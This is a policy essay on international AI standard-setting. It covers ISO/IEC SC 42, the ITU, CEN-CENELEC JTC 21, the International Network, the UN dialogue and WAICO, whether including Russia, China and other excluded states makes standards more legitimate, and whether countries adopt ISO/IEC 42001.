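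In spring 2026 Russia gained a minor role connected to SC 42 through a ballot in another ISO committee, TC 154. The ballot passed by seven votes to none, with twelve abstentions. ISO/TC 154's *Appointment of the liaison representatives from TC 154* (2026) records that the committee's two representatives to SC 42 are an expert nominated by Russia's GOST R and a South Korean nominee. The Russian nominee also became the committee's only representative to two other ISO groups, including the one on IT governance.

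The post carries no vote and gives Russia almost nothing new in SC 42, where GOST R already appoints experts and votes. It matters more as a sign that an ISO committee would still appoint a Russian nominee in 2026, even though most of those voting abstained.

Around 2024, Belarus, Iran, North Korea and Cuba were not among SC 42's 39 P-members, though all four may join. SC 42 has since added ten P-members, which could include one or more of the four, as the business plan gives only totals for 2025. Belarusian officials are drawing on Russian expertise for the 20 to 25 AI standards they planned to introduce in 2026, according to Radio Belarus' *Belarus to introduce 20-25 new AI standards in 2026* (2026).

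### The ITU's study groups

The ITU's study groups each cover a field, such as multimedia or security, and deal with AI as it comes up there, instead of leaving it to a single committee. Study Group 21, which covers multimedia, works on benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks used to compare AI systems. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the group was the basis for a workshop on testing at the ITU's AI for Good summit in Geneva in July 2026.

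Chinese organizations are very active in this work. An official from China's industry ministry told 经济日报 that these organizations had helped develop ITU standards for evaluating foundation models, the large models that companies build other products on, and requirements for AI in robots and other physical machines. The ministry plans to propose more, including standards for testing industrial uses of AI and for AI agents that work together.

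At the July summit, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the same ministry, started an initiative on evaluating foundation models. It invited organizations around the world to pool their benchmarks and testing capacity. The International Network works on almost the same subject, but China isn't a member. China is a full member of the ITU, so it can pursue the subject there, and Russia, Iran and Cuba can join in. If both efforts succeed, developers might get two sets of advice on how to run the same test.

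The AI standards that ISO and IEC write could end up compatible with the ITU's. The three organizations held a joint summit on AI standards in Seoul in December 2025 and issued a statement promising to use international standards to make AI inclusive, safe and secure. More than 300 people from 65 countries attended, according to ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025). Such a promise is easy to make, and the ITU's liaison status in SC 42, the joint ISO/IEC committee on AI, is a more practical link. It lets ITU staff see the committee's drafts and point out where two projects overlap.

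The ITU also has a new AI for Good Global Commission, which doesn't write standards. Its members, about 44 in all, include heads of state, leaders of UN agencies and company executives, and its stated priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. The executives Tanner and colleagues name all come from North American companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic. American firms therefore have at least one prominent place at the ITU, even though Washington wants the ITU to stay out of AI governance.

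### JTC 21 and the European standards

CEN and CENELEC created JTC 21 in 2021, and the Danish standards body runs its secretariat. Its voting members are the national bodies of 34 European countries, including the United Kingdom, Turkey and Serbia as well as the EU's members. JTC 21 wrote EN 18286, the quality management standard for the AI Act.

National bodies send the experts, so a company from outside Europe can take part if it has a European subsidiary and a national body accepts its staff. An engineer from the German office of a Chinese company could in principle help draft a European AI standard, though the Chinese national body couldn't send anyone. Russia has no comparable route in practice, because CEN and CENELEC asked their committees in 2022 to exclude Russians who were taking part informally.

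JTC 21 and SC 42 are more closely linked than their memberships suggest. The Vienna Agreement allows ISO and CEN to develop one text together and vote on it in parallel. SC 42 appointed representatives to JTC 21 in October 2021, and a year later it set up a group to look for joint projects.

ISO/IEC TS 22440, a series on functional safety, covers AI in equipment whose failure could injure someone. SC 42 planned a joint ballot on it with the European committee JTC 21 and an IEC subcommittee. Russia's GOST R would be able to vote on the text in SC 42, although CEN and CENELEC have blocked Russian experts from work on European standards. European governments therefore can't keep Russia away from every text Europe might adopt unless they stop using international ones.

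The collaboration has been difficult. In 2024, SC 42's leaders listed using the Vienna Agreement and its IEC and CENELEC counterpart among their challenges, and a year later they were still discussing it with ISO, IEC and JTC 1. A likely reason is that standards for the AI Act have to match the Act's legal requirements closely, and an international committee has no particular reason to follow them.

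Fan Kefeng, a Chinese official, said that EU bodies had adopted ISO/IEC 5259-4, a China-led standard on managing data quality, as an important technical reference for assessing compliance. A technical reference is much weaker than the presumption of conformity that EN 18286 gives, and Fan's institute, which works on these standards, has an interest in making the adoption sound important. Even on a modest reading, though, European specialists found a China-led standard good enough to use.

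### The International Network

None of the seven places in the table is among the International Network's ten members. The UK government has coordinated the Network since December 2025. Unlike ISO, the Network has no membership rules that an outsider could use to demand a seat.

The Network's first best practice document covers details such as which settings to use when a model generates answers, how to score the answers, what to log and how to fix common bugs. These details matter because two laboratories can run the same benchmark on the same model and get different scores if one allows longer answers or marks them more strictly. Little of this is sensitive, and the Network has published the document. A tester in Moscow or Shanghai can therefore follow it, but couldn't object to any of it before the members agreed.

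Some of the papers AISI lists are by individual institutes and don't commit the others, so the members have agreed on less than the number of publications might suggest. Singapore's institute wrote about testing a whole AI system, including its tools and safeguards, instead of only the model. The French institute advised evaluators with little time or computing power to work out first which decision a test will inform and what result would change it. The Network plans further joint guidance, especially on AI agents.

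Some of this work may reach a wider group. Singapore belongs to both the Network and SC 42, and in April 2026 it proposed an SC 42 standard on testing generative AI with benchmarks and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The Chinese and Russian national bodies can comment and vote on that proposal. A small group could develop a method that a larger one then turns into an international standard. This would give the excluded states a say, but at a later stage, when the basic choices would be harder to change.

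By contrast, the EU is a full member of the Network but has no vote in SC 42, where the European Commission is only a liaison organization. EU member countries vote there individually.

### The UN's dialogue and scientific panel

The UN held the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues call it the first international forum on AI to bring together all 193 member states, along with companies, researchers and civil society. As UN members, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba had a right to attend, but Taiwan did not.

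The dialogue can't adopt technical standards, and one of its four themes, "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", is broad enough to mean almost anything. The consultations beforehand drew over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help with skills, computing power and institutions. Most other groups put safety first. This weakens the case that a broader membership would produce stricter safety standards, because many of the governments that would gain a voice want access to AI more urgently than they want limits on it.

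The dialogue may also be short-lived, since the General Assembly has not yet given it a mandate beyond its next meeting, in New York in May 2027. The United States took part at the working level, with a White House adviser who spoke mainly about adoption and economic growth. At a Brookings discussion later in July, some participants thought the Geneva meeting was the first real chance for governments in the Global South to influence AI governance, while others found it too abstract.

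The UN's scientific panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms. The UN chose them from candidates in 140 countries, and they come from all five UN regions. At most two can have the same nationality, so neither China nor the United States can dominate the panel by numbers. Members serve as individuals, so a Russian or Iranian expert could take part without representing a sanctioned government.

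Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate, co-chair the panel. They chose not to make policy recommendations in its first report because they thought recommendations would politicize the evidence. Standards committees can't avoid making recommendations, because a standard has to set out what people should do.

According to the report, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has about 15%, and all other countries share the remaining 10%. Leaving Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea and Cuba out of a testing network therefore excludes only a small part of the world's capacity to train advanced models, while leaving out China excludes the second-largest national share. Computing power isn't the only consideration, since Russia could still misuse a model that somebody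 else trained, but an argument for including China doesn't automatically apply to Russia.

### WAICO

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and its 29 founders signed the agreement a year later. They include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, plus 10 African and 12 Asian countries (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). Russia, Belarus and Cuba are under broad sanctions, and Venezuela has also faced extensive US measures. Neither Stan nor Xinhua names Iran or North Korea as a signatory, but together they name only 11 of the 29.

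WAICO doesn't appear to have an explicit mandate to write standards. Its founding agreement commits it to promoting international cooperation and global governance so that AI is beneficial, safe and fair, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). These aims are general enough to leave room for work on standards, but they don't require it.

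Belarus's state press has read more into WAICO's aims. SB News' *Development under control* describes them as wider cooperation, better access to technology and secure solutions, "which in practice means harmonising standards", along with technical compatibility and support for open-source software. This is a Belarusian interpretation, from an article that praises China's approach and accuses the West of wanting a monopoly on AI. Belarus, which lost its links to the European standards bodies in 2022 and holds no posts in SC 42, has good reasons to hope that WAICO will harmonise standards.

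"Harmonising" could mean that WAICO's members agree to adopt the same ISO and ITU standards, which would help those organizations, or that they write their own. China has less reason than Belarus to want separate standards. It has put almost 400 experts into ISO and IEC's work on AI and says it is moving from participating to leading, and Europe and Japan are more likely to accept an ISO standard than one from Shanghai. WAICO would be more useful to China on subjects where it expects to lose in SC 42 or wants to reach agreement without the United States.

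WAICO's founders do not form a single bloc. Serbia's national body votes in CEN and CENELEC, so it has a say on the standards for the EU's AI Act. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure supply chains for chips and AI, at a summit in Washington three weeks before it signed the WAICO agreement. It is also a P-member of SC 42. Kazakhstan has so far avoided choosing between the two bodies, but if WAICO starts writing standards that compete with SC 42's, it will have to decide which ones its companies should follow.

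## Does broad membership make a standard more legitimate?

If WAICO starts writing AI standards, supporters of SC 42 will probably say that its standards are more legitimate because it has more than twice as many members as WAICO. WAICO's supporters could reply that many of those members probably sent nobody to SC 42's last plenary. Both sides would be assuming that legitimacy comes from who takes part.

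A standard's legitimacy may come from things other than broad membership. Fritz Scharpf, a political scientist who wrote about the European Union, distinguished between letting people take part in decisions (input) and solving their problems (output). Vivien Schmidt later added throughput, the quality of the process in between, such as whether it is open and whether those who run it are accountable. A committee of 75 countries would have broader participation than a group of ten governments. But the ten would have a fairer procedure and a better result if they published their drafts, answered each objection and produced a very good test, while the committee ignored every comment from its smaller members and approved a test that didn't work.

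In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) mainly ask whether a body has a right to set rules, not whether people believe it does. They think people have a reason to follow a legitimate body's rules even if they haven't judged the content of each one. A hospital relies on ISO and IEC in roughly this way when it buys software from a company certified against ISO/IEC 42001 without reading the standard.

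Some rules work even if people don't trust whoever set them. Once everyone else drives on one side of the road, each driver gains by doing the same, and few people care which side it is. A shared format for logging test results would be similar. But how much risk to the public an AI developer may accept is a moral question that people disagree about, so it matters much more who decides.

### Should those bound by a standard have a say in it?

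The argument for giving people a say in a standard is that a rule has to be justified to those who live under it. People usually know their own interests better than others do, and a committee easily overlooks people who aren't represented on it. Suppose a standard treats a model as safe because it refuses dangerous requests in English. If the model answers the same requests in Persian, people in Iran would bear some of the risk, and they would have good reason to want someone on the committee who might notice the problem.

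One objection is that standards are voluntary. A developer in Minsk who dislikes ISO/IEC 23894, the guidance on AI risk, can ignore it, and it's hard to see why anyone would owe the developer a vote on it. The objection is weaker for EN 18286, since a Chinese company that sells high-risk AI in Europe must follow it or prove some other way that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Even then, the pressure comes from the Act, not from CEN and CENELEC, so the company's complaint is with the EU's lawmakers. Countries routinely set conditions for imports without giving the exporting country a vote.

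Another objection is that a delegation may speak for its government but not its people. Buchanan and Keohane argue that a state that systematically violates its citizens' rights cannot confer legitimacy on an international body. Requiring every state's consent would, they say, give "a legitimacy veto to tyrannies". Russia's vote in SC 42, for example, hardly represents Nikolay Glukhin, a peaceful protester whom the police apparently traced with facial recognition. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Russia had violated his rights.

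This objection also applies to democracies, though less strongly. Nobody elected the software engineers on ANSI's delegations. Buchanan and Keohane accept that voters have little influence by the time a decision reaches an international body, and that democratic governments tend to neglect foreigners. They still think a legitimate body should normally have the continuing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights. On their view, Russia's participation might have practical benefits, but it would not give SC 42 a stronger right to set rules.

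Membership can also be nominal, because taking part costs money. A national body with one part-time expert can't follow more than a few of SC 42's projects. If it abstains on the rest, it still counts as a member but contributes almost nothing to the committee's decisions. Counting only the countries that send experts would measure breadth more accurately, and the number would probably be much smaller. Unlike the objection about governments, this one can be addressed in practice by paying for travel, training and time.

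Buchanan and Keohane's standard gives membership only a modest role. Besides the consent of democratic states, they want an institution to avoid serious injustice, provide benefits that no feasible alternative would provide much better, and keep to its own procedures and goals. Outsiders often can't check whether it meets these conditions, so it should also publish the relevant information, justify its decisions and let outsiders challenge its aims. If it refuses, they can assume it doesn't meet them.

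ISO and IEC do badly on openness to outsiders, since their discussions are confidential and most finished standards cost money to read. Admitting more countries would not change either practice. The International Network publishes its guidance but doesn't have to answer outsiders who object to that guidance.

Small groups can still be legitimate on this kind of view. *Protecting Future Generations Through Minilateralism* applies similar criteria to climate clubs, groups of countries that cooperate on emissions and may pressure others to join. It concludes that even penalties for staying out can be legitimate if they are proportionate and the club meets the other criteria. The International Network doesn't penalize anyone for staying out, so it should qualify as legitimate more easily.

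Clubs often grow, which makes them more representative. But RIFS (2026), a sustainability research institute in Potsdam, warns that growth also brings more diverse interests and slower decisions.

### What trade law requires

Trade law gives international standards a special status, but only if the body that sets them is open. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, governments must base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for the purpose. Trade judges presume that a regulation following such a standard is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though another country can try to show otherwise.

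A voluntary standard can be hard for a government to ignore. The EU once reserved the name "sardines" for a single species found mainly in European waters. A standard from Codex Alimentarius, the UN's food standards body, allowed Peru to sell a related fish as a type of sardine. Peru took the EU to the WTO and won in 2002.

The agreement doesn't list the bodies whose standards count. In November 2000 the WTO committee that oversees it agreed on six principles for writing international standards:

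- Transparency: the body publishes its plans and gives interested parties time to comment on drafts.
- Openness: membership is open without discrimination to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members, at every stage of the work.
- Impartiality and consensus: the process favors no particular country or supplier and tries to reconcile opposing views.
- Effectiveness and relevance: standards meet real regulatory and market needs.
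- Coherence: bodies avoid duplicating or contradicting each other's work.
- Development: developing countries get practical help to take part.

Only the openness principle concerns who may join. The development principle addresses seats held in name only, but it is much easier to satisfy on paper than in practice.

The WTO's Appellate Body applied the openness test in 2012, in a dispute over American "dolphin-safe" labels for tuna. Mexico said the United States should have used the definition from a regional agreement on protecting dolphins. The judges decided the definition was not an international standard because new countries could join the agreement only if the existing parties agreed to invite them.

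The International Network admits members in the same way, so its guidance on evaluating AI would almost certainly fail the test too. Other governments would have no duty under the agreement to base their rules on it, and a government that did would not get the presumption in its favor. If SC 42 had published a standard on the same subject, that government might also have to explain why it hadn't used it. EN 18286 has the same weakness, since only European national bodies can vote on it. The EU would probably defend choosing it over ISO/IEC 42001 by arguing that the latter is not designed to protect health, safety and fundamental rights in the way the AI Act requires.

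The openness test protects only some of the places that standards bodies leave out.

| Place | Position in the WTO | Must an international standards body be open to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Member since 2012 | Yes |
| Cuba | Member since 1995 | Yes |
| China | Member since 2001 | Yes |
| Taiwan | Member since 2002, as a separate customs territory | Yes |
| Belarus | Applicant | No |
| Iran | Applicant | No |
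| North Korea | Has not applied | No |

WTO members suspended work on Belarus's application after the invasion of Ukraine, as Buscemi notes. A body could turn away Belarus, Iran and North Korea and still pass the openness test. If ISO expelled Russia, anyone defending the decision would have to argue that expelling a member for its conduct is not discrimination, which the principles don't settle.

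Taiwan is a WTO member, but ISO's rule on UN recognition keeps it out, so on a literal reading ISO isn't open to all WTO members either. In practice, governments still treat ISO as the standard example of an international body, and the trade agreement borrows definitions from an ISO and IEC guide.

A closed club gives up a fairly small legal benefit. The WTO agreement covers goods, and it is uncertain whether that includes AI software supplied online, though the EU notified the WTO of its draft AI Act under this agreement. Countries can also invoke national security. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019, so a government that loses a case can often block the result by appealing. The International Network could still get the benefit later if its members took their method to SC 42 for a vote.

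### What surveys and experiments show

Surveys can measure whether people believe a body is legitimate, but few vary its membership directly. Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, tested how procedure and performance affect confidence in international organizations among about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. Some respondents read a short positive statement about the UN or the International Monetary Fund (IMF), while a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated their confidence in the organization from 0 to 10.

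| What the statement was about | Increase in confidence, in points |
|---|---|
| Good effects on democracy within countries | 0.53 |
| Efficient decisions | 0.46 |
| Open decision-making, such as public meetings | 0.43 |
| Equal sharing of benefits | 0.38 |
| Solving problems effectively | 0.37 |
| An equal say in decisions | 0.26 |

All six statements raised confidence, so both procedure and performance matter. The largest effect was about as big as the gap in confidence between the UN Security Council and the IMF. The statement about an equal say, which is the closest of the six to ISO's rule of one country, one vote, had the smallest effect. This ranking is only suggestive, since the study mainly compared each statement with the control group rather than with the other statements. Results also varied by subject, and no statement had a clear effect on confidence in the UN's work on climate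 change.

Ferry, Lim and colleagues (2026) studied enlargement more directly in *Making the Club Stronger*. In four experiments between 2023 and 2025, they told some respondents that Croatia or Bulgaria had joined the euro or Schengen, Europe's passport-free travel area, and then asked about the EU.

In the first experiment, the news about Croatia slightly raised the EU's perceived legitimacy among 1,104 Italians, by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations. A second survey of 1,374 Italians found no clear effect. Among 1,119 Swiss respondents, the news raised perceived legitimacy only when they also read that the United States was becoming a less reliable partner. Among 3,418 Germans, it did so when the text mentioned the conditions that new members had to meet, but the effect was only about 4% and the statistical evidence was weak.

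These results provide little support for admitting rivals to a standards body. ISO doesn't require an applicant's government to adopt common policies before joining. A shared threat can't do much to unite a committee if some members regard others as the threat. Ferry and colleagues themselves caution that enlarging an organization with nearly universal membership may not affect public opinion.

Gampfer (2016), in *Minilateralism or the UNFCCC?*, asked people in the United States and India to judge hypothetical climate agreements with varying features. Agreements among small groups of countries tended to get low support. Support rose when the group combined members-only benefits with sanctions on outsiders, which would be surprising if respondents mainly worried about fairness to outsiders.

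Who leads an organization also affects how people see it. *China's Leadership of IOs* (Arias and Hulvey, 2024) found in an experiment in Brazil and France that Chinese leadership of the UN improved China's reputation but lowered the UN's legitimacy. American leadership also lowered the UN's legitimacy, so the respondents may have disliked control by any great power. Brutger's *At What Cost?* found in an experiment on Americans that liberals disliked US dominance of international organizations because it made the organizations seem less fair.

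*Polarizing the United Nations* (Hulvey, 2023) reports an experiment with diplomats on rules for the internet. China's leadership caused a backlash from liberal states, but the values it promoted did not, and non-liberal states kept supporting the proposals. If this holds for AI, a sensible Chinese draft might win fewer votes in SC 42 than the same draft would under a Singaporean editor.

The best experimental evidence for mixed membership comes from *Authoritarian States and the Architecture of Global Governance*, a 2026 thesis at the University of Washington. It surveyed 1,227 people in Australia and 1,134 in the Philippines about whether their country should send back political refugees. Some respondents read that international law protects the refugees' human rights, and others that it requires respect for the sovereignty of the country they fled. The text then named democracies, non-democracies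 or both as supporters of the law, or named no supporters.

In the Philippines, the human rights argument increased support for letting the refugees stay when its backers included both democracies and non-democracies, but not when they were all one or the other. The sovereignty argument lowered average support among Filipinos from 3.2 to about 2.8 on a five-point scale, whoever backed it. Australians were mostly indifferent to who the backers were. So a mixed group of states can sometimes be more persuasive, but this doesn't seem to be a general rule.

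None of these studies asked about a technical standard or about AI. Most also surveyed the general public, while regulators, buyers and engineers decide whether to use an AI standard. Verhaegen, Scholte and Tallberg (2021), in *Explaining elite perceptions of legitimacy in global governance*, come closer by surveying 860 people in elite positions in Russia and other countries. How legitimate these people considered an organization depended a good deal on how democratic, effective and fair they thought it was. A more direct test would give regulators the same draft AI standard, label it at random as the work of SC 42, the International Network or WAICO, and ask whether they would cite it in a rule.

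Giving a country a seat on a standards committee might make the committee more legitimate mostly in that country. Clark, Mikulaschek and Morse (2024) argue that people view the UN more favorably once their country joins the Security Council, partly because they prefer organizations in which their country has influence. If standards bodies work the same way, Russia's vote in SC 42 might improve the committee's standing in Russia but not in Poland.

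### Keeping an aggressor in its seat

In Poland, broad membership might even do harm. Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, made the general argument to the UN Security Council in April 2022, when Russia could veto any decision about its own war. He said the Council should remove Russia, reform itself or, if it could do neither, dissolve. A month earlier, in a debate at the International Labour Organization (ILO), Canada said on behalf of itself and 54 other states that international organizations could not "stay silent" or "remain indifferent" (quoted in Buscemi).

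One argument against broad membership is that a body's choice of members shows what conduct it will tolerate. Buchanan and Keohane give the example of the UN Commission on Human Rights, which lost credibility because its members included notorious human rights abusers. Libya chaired it in 2003, and the UN replaced it in 2006. But the Commission's job was to protect human rights, so its members' abuses contradicted its purpose. The same conflict need not arise in technical standard-setting, because a country that has invaded its neighbor can still give sound advice on a standard for screw threads.

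AI safety falls somewhere in between. A definition of machine learning has little to do with how a government behaves. But SC 42 also writes standards on bias and on assessing AI's impact on people, and Russia, which uses facial recognition to find peaceful protesters, has a vote on them. Critics can reasonably say that this makes the committee's work on trustworthy AI look less serious, even if Russia never changes the text.

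Removing Russia would also lower a body's standing, but with different people. At the ILO, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Brazil and Indonesia objected to what they called the politicization of technical issues. The ILO's measures against Russia passed by 42 votes to 2, with 8 abstentions. The UN General Assembly was more divided when it suspended Russia from the Human Rights Council, by 93 votes to 24 with 58 abstentions.

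Buscemi describes a choice between keeping a difficult member engaged, in the hope of influencing it, and drawing red lines to protect the organization's reputation. Suspension often ends engagement altogether. Russia announced its withdrawal from the Human Rights Council, the Council of Europe and the World Tourism Organization when they suspended it or were preparing to do so.

A body that punishes one invasion and not another can also be accused of double standards. The United States and the United Kingdom kept their seats in ISO after they invaded Iraq in 2003, as the Soviet Union had after its own invasions. If ISO expelled Russia now, it would have to explain why it was treating Russia differently.

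In March 2022, ISO stopped the meetings that Russia led but let Russia keep its vote. The experiments on leadership give some support to this compromise, because respondents and diplomats reacted to who was in charge. But the experiments didn't test how people react to a rival that only has a vote.

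## Do states adopt standards they helped to write?

Russia has kept its vote in SC 42 and has turned much of the committee's work into Russian standards. China has adopted the committee's best-known text almost word for word. Supporters of broad membership could cite both cases as evidence that a seat leads to adoption, although countries that never voted on a standard often adopt it too. A country can also list a standard in its national catalogue for years without any developer changing what it does.

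### Catalogues, rules and practice

A country can adopt a standard in its national catalogue, in its laws and contracts, or in what its developers do. A catalogue entry mostly requires a translation and a committee's approval. Only changes in developers' practice make anyone safer, but they are by far the hardest to observe, so most of the evidence concerns catalogues.

Russia adds standards to its catalogue readily, so another one on AI is mostly evidence that someone in Russia wanted the text in Russian. Anton Shalaev, the head of GOST R, told the Russian government's newspaper, Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026), that his agency had about 4,000 standards in progress in 2026. Russia has 41,500 in force, including a recent one on chak-chak, a sweet made of fried dough and honey. Shalaev also said that producers often propose new standards.

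### ISO/IEC 42001 around the world

ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on AI management systems, came out in December 2023. China issued its version, GB/T 45081-2024, on 28 November 2024, effective the same day. According to the foreword in *GB/T 45081-2024* (2024), a standards vendor's page with a draft translation, the Chinese text is equivalent to the international one, with only the title changed. The prefix GB/T marks a recommended standard, so Chinese companies need not follow it. Huawei and iFlytek, both on the US Entity List, were among the companies that drafted the Chinese version.

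Russia followed in January 2025 with GOST R ISO/IEC 42001, whose text is identical to the international standard's, according to www1.ru's *Russian Artificial Intelligence Meets Global Safety and Ethics Standards* (2025). ISO has no Russian edition of the standard. The Soviet delegation promised in 1946 to handle translation into Russian, and Russians still do this work.

Iran has long adopted ISO and IEC standards as national standards, but it's unclear whether it has done so with ISO/IEC 42001.

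| Country | Place in SC 42 | National version of ISO/IEC 42001 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | P-member | AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | February 2024 |
| United States | P-member, with the chair | INCITS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023 (2024) | 2024 |
| Singapore | P-member | SS ISO/IEC 42001:2024 | 2024 |
| China | P-member, leads a working group | GB/T 45081-2024 | November 2024 |
| Russia | P-member | GOST R ISO/IEC 42001 | January 2025 |
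| Azerbaijan | P-member | AZS ISO/IEC 42001:2025 | July 2025 |
| Japan | P-member, with three posts | JIS Q 42001:2025 | August 2025 |
| Slovenia | Not a P-member around 2024 | SIST ISO/IEC 42001:2025 | November 2025 |
| New Zealand | Not a P-member around 2024 | Draft, DZ ISO/IEC 42001:2025 | 2025 |
| Iran | Not a P-member around 2024 | Unclear | |
| Taiwan | Ineligible | Unclear | |

Standards Australia (2024) announced its adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 about two months after ISO and IEC published the standard. The United States and Singapore also adopted it in 2024 (ANSI, *INCITS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023 (2024)*, 2024; Singapore Standards eShop, *SS ISO/IEC 42001:2024*, 2024). All three countries could use the English text unchanged.

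Holding office in the committee does not seem to have made countries adopt ISO/IEC 42001 faster. The Japanese national body held three of the committee's posts and Russia held none, yet the Japanese version, JSA's *JIS Q 42001:2025* (2025), came out about seven months after the Russian one. CEN and CENELEC adopted the text as a European standard only in 2026. BSI says its *BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) has no technical differences from the 2023 edition.

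Neither Slovenia nor New Zealand was among SC 42's 39 P-members around 2024, but Slovenia's standards body, SIST (2025), published an identical version of the standard, and Standards New Zealand released a draft, *DZ ISO/IEC 42001:2025* (2025), for public consultation. Both cases count against the view that participation drives adoption. They are weak evidence about countries with no seat at all, though, because either country may have followed the work as an observer or joined since.

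Taiwan would be a clearer test because it can't join ISO. In March 2024, Taiwan's standards bureau introduced ISO/IEC 42001 in its newsletter as the world's first standard for AI management systems. A national standard would be much better evidence of adoption than this publicity.

### Testing and risk standards in Russia

Russia has gone well beyond adopting ISO/IEC 42001. Its technical committee on AI, TC 164, mirrors SC 42 and acts as Russia's standing national body for this work in ISO, according to Moscow State University (2024). The people who comment on SC 42's drafts can therefore also prepare the Russian versions. The university and the Institute of the Information Society, which has sent experts to SC 42, drafted the Russian version of the committee's AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989. Rosstandart, the agency that represents Russia in ISO as GOST R, dated its order on the standard 28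 October 2024, according to its catalogue entry, *GOST R 71476-2024* (2024).

The most useful of these texts for testing is probably ISO/IEC 25059, a quality model that lists the properties of an AI system that a tester should look at, such as robustness and transparency. Russia adopted it within a year of its publication, but only as a provisional standard, Rosstandart's *PNST 842-2023* (2023). The provisional standard took effect on 1 January 2024 and will lapse on 1 January 2027 unless Russia extends or replaces it.

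Russia sometimes modifies the international standards it adopts. Rosstandart's *GOST R 71539-2024* (2024), on the life cycle of AI systems, is a modified version of ISO/IEC 5338.

Russia seems to have no permanent version of ISO/IEC 23894, the general guidance on AI risk. The impact assessment standard prepared by the Institute of the Information Society cites ISO/IEC 42001 by its Russian number but the risk guidance only by its international one. Russia wrote its own risk standard for AI in medical devices, Rosstandart's *GOST R 71737-2024* (2024), which draws on Russian versions of two older ISO standards, one on medical devices and one on risk in general. It is harder to establish whether China or Iran has adopted the quality model or the risk guidance.

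### From the catalogue to the contract

Russia's ISO-based standards come closest to having force in purchasing. Rosstandart's *GOST R 71752-2024* (2024) covers what a customer should put in the technical specification when ordering an AI system, and refers to several Russian standards that derive from ISO's. A ministry that followed it would pass SC 42's definitions and procedures on to its suppliers. The standards also refer to each other. A supplier that has to meet Rosstandart's *GOST R 71484.3-2024* (2024), on managing data quality, is also referred to ISO/IEC 42001. None of this shows how many Russian ministries use the standards when they buy software.

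Azerbaijan's adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 fulfilled one item in the action plan for its 2025 to 2028 AI strategy, according to *Azerbaijan adopts new state standard on artificial intelligence systems* (Novruz, 2025). The plan commits the government to adopting the standard, which is much weaker than requiring companies to follow it.

Taiwan has gone further with an older standard from SC 42's parent committee. ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for managing information security, and Taiwan's cybersecurity rules require its more sensitive government agencies to be certified to it or to the Taiwanese version, CNS 27001. Taiwan had no vote on the standard. A government that ISO excludes can still write ISO standards into its own law if it finds them useful enough.

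Governments can also regulate AI without waiting for a standards committee. CNews (2026) reported that Russia's Federal Service for Technical and Export Control updated its security requirements for personal data in July 2026, and that the new version will cover the use of AI. Russian developers have to follow a rule like this regardless of which standards are in the catalogue.

There is little evidence that any of these standards has changed what developers do. By July 2025 Yandex, one of Russia's largest technology companies, had become the first Russian company with a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001. TÜV AUSTRIA Standards & Compliance did the audit and put the number of such certificates worldwide at no more than 50, www1.ru reported. Yandex's head of compliance training said the company began building its AI security processes long before it launched YandexGPT, its language model. If so,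 the auditors mostly confirmed what Yandex was already doing, which is useful but isn't a change in practice.

Research on older management standards is mildly encouraging. In 2005, Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash compared more than 3,000 American industrial facilities and found that those certified to ISO 14001, on environmental management, cut their pollution faster than the others. They corrected statistically for the likelihood that cleaner companies are more inclined to seek certification, though such corrections are never perfect. The study was possible because American factories have to report their emissions. AI developers have no comparable duty to report harms, so nobody could yet repeat the study for ISO/IEC 42001.

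### Does a seat cause adoption?

States with committee seats are clearly more likely to adopt the resulting standards, but this would be true even if the seats had no effect on adoption. A country with a large AI industry has good reasons both to send experts to SC 42 and to adopt the finished standard at home.

At an ISO subcommittee meeting in August 2026, Russia proposed a new standard on using AI in measurement, according to Prime (2026), a Russian business news agency. Russia will presumably adopt the standard if ISO publishes it. But because Russia asked for it, adoption wouldn't be evidence that taking part in standard-setting had changed Russia's behavior.

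No published study seems to isolate the effect of a committee seat on adoption. The closest research concerns why companies get certified and what standards do for trade:

- Isin Guler, Mauro Guillén and John Muir Macpherson (2002) followed the spread of ISO 9000 quality certificates through 85 countries between 1993 and 1998. Governments and foreign multinationals did much to spread them, and so did trade ties.
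- Prakash and Potoski (2006) studied ISO 14001 in 108 countries over seven years. A country's companies were more likely to get certified if the country's main export markets had already taken up the standard.
- Johannes Moenius (2004) estimated from trade between 12 countries that a 10% increase in the number of standards two countries share goes with roughly 3% more trade between them.
- Joseph Clougherty and Michał Grajek (2014) found that ISO 9000 helped trade most for countries that already had many certificates, most of them European. For countries with few, it acted as a barrier.

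In the two studies of certification, customers and governments explain much of the uptake, and neither study covered who had written the standard. The trade results could mean that countries gain from standards they write, since Europeans have always been prominent in ISO, but they fit equally well with the explanation that rich exporters benefit from almost any common standard.

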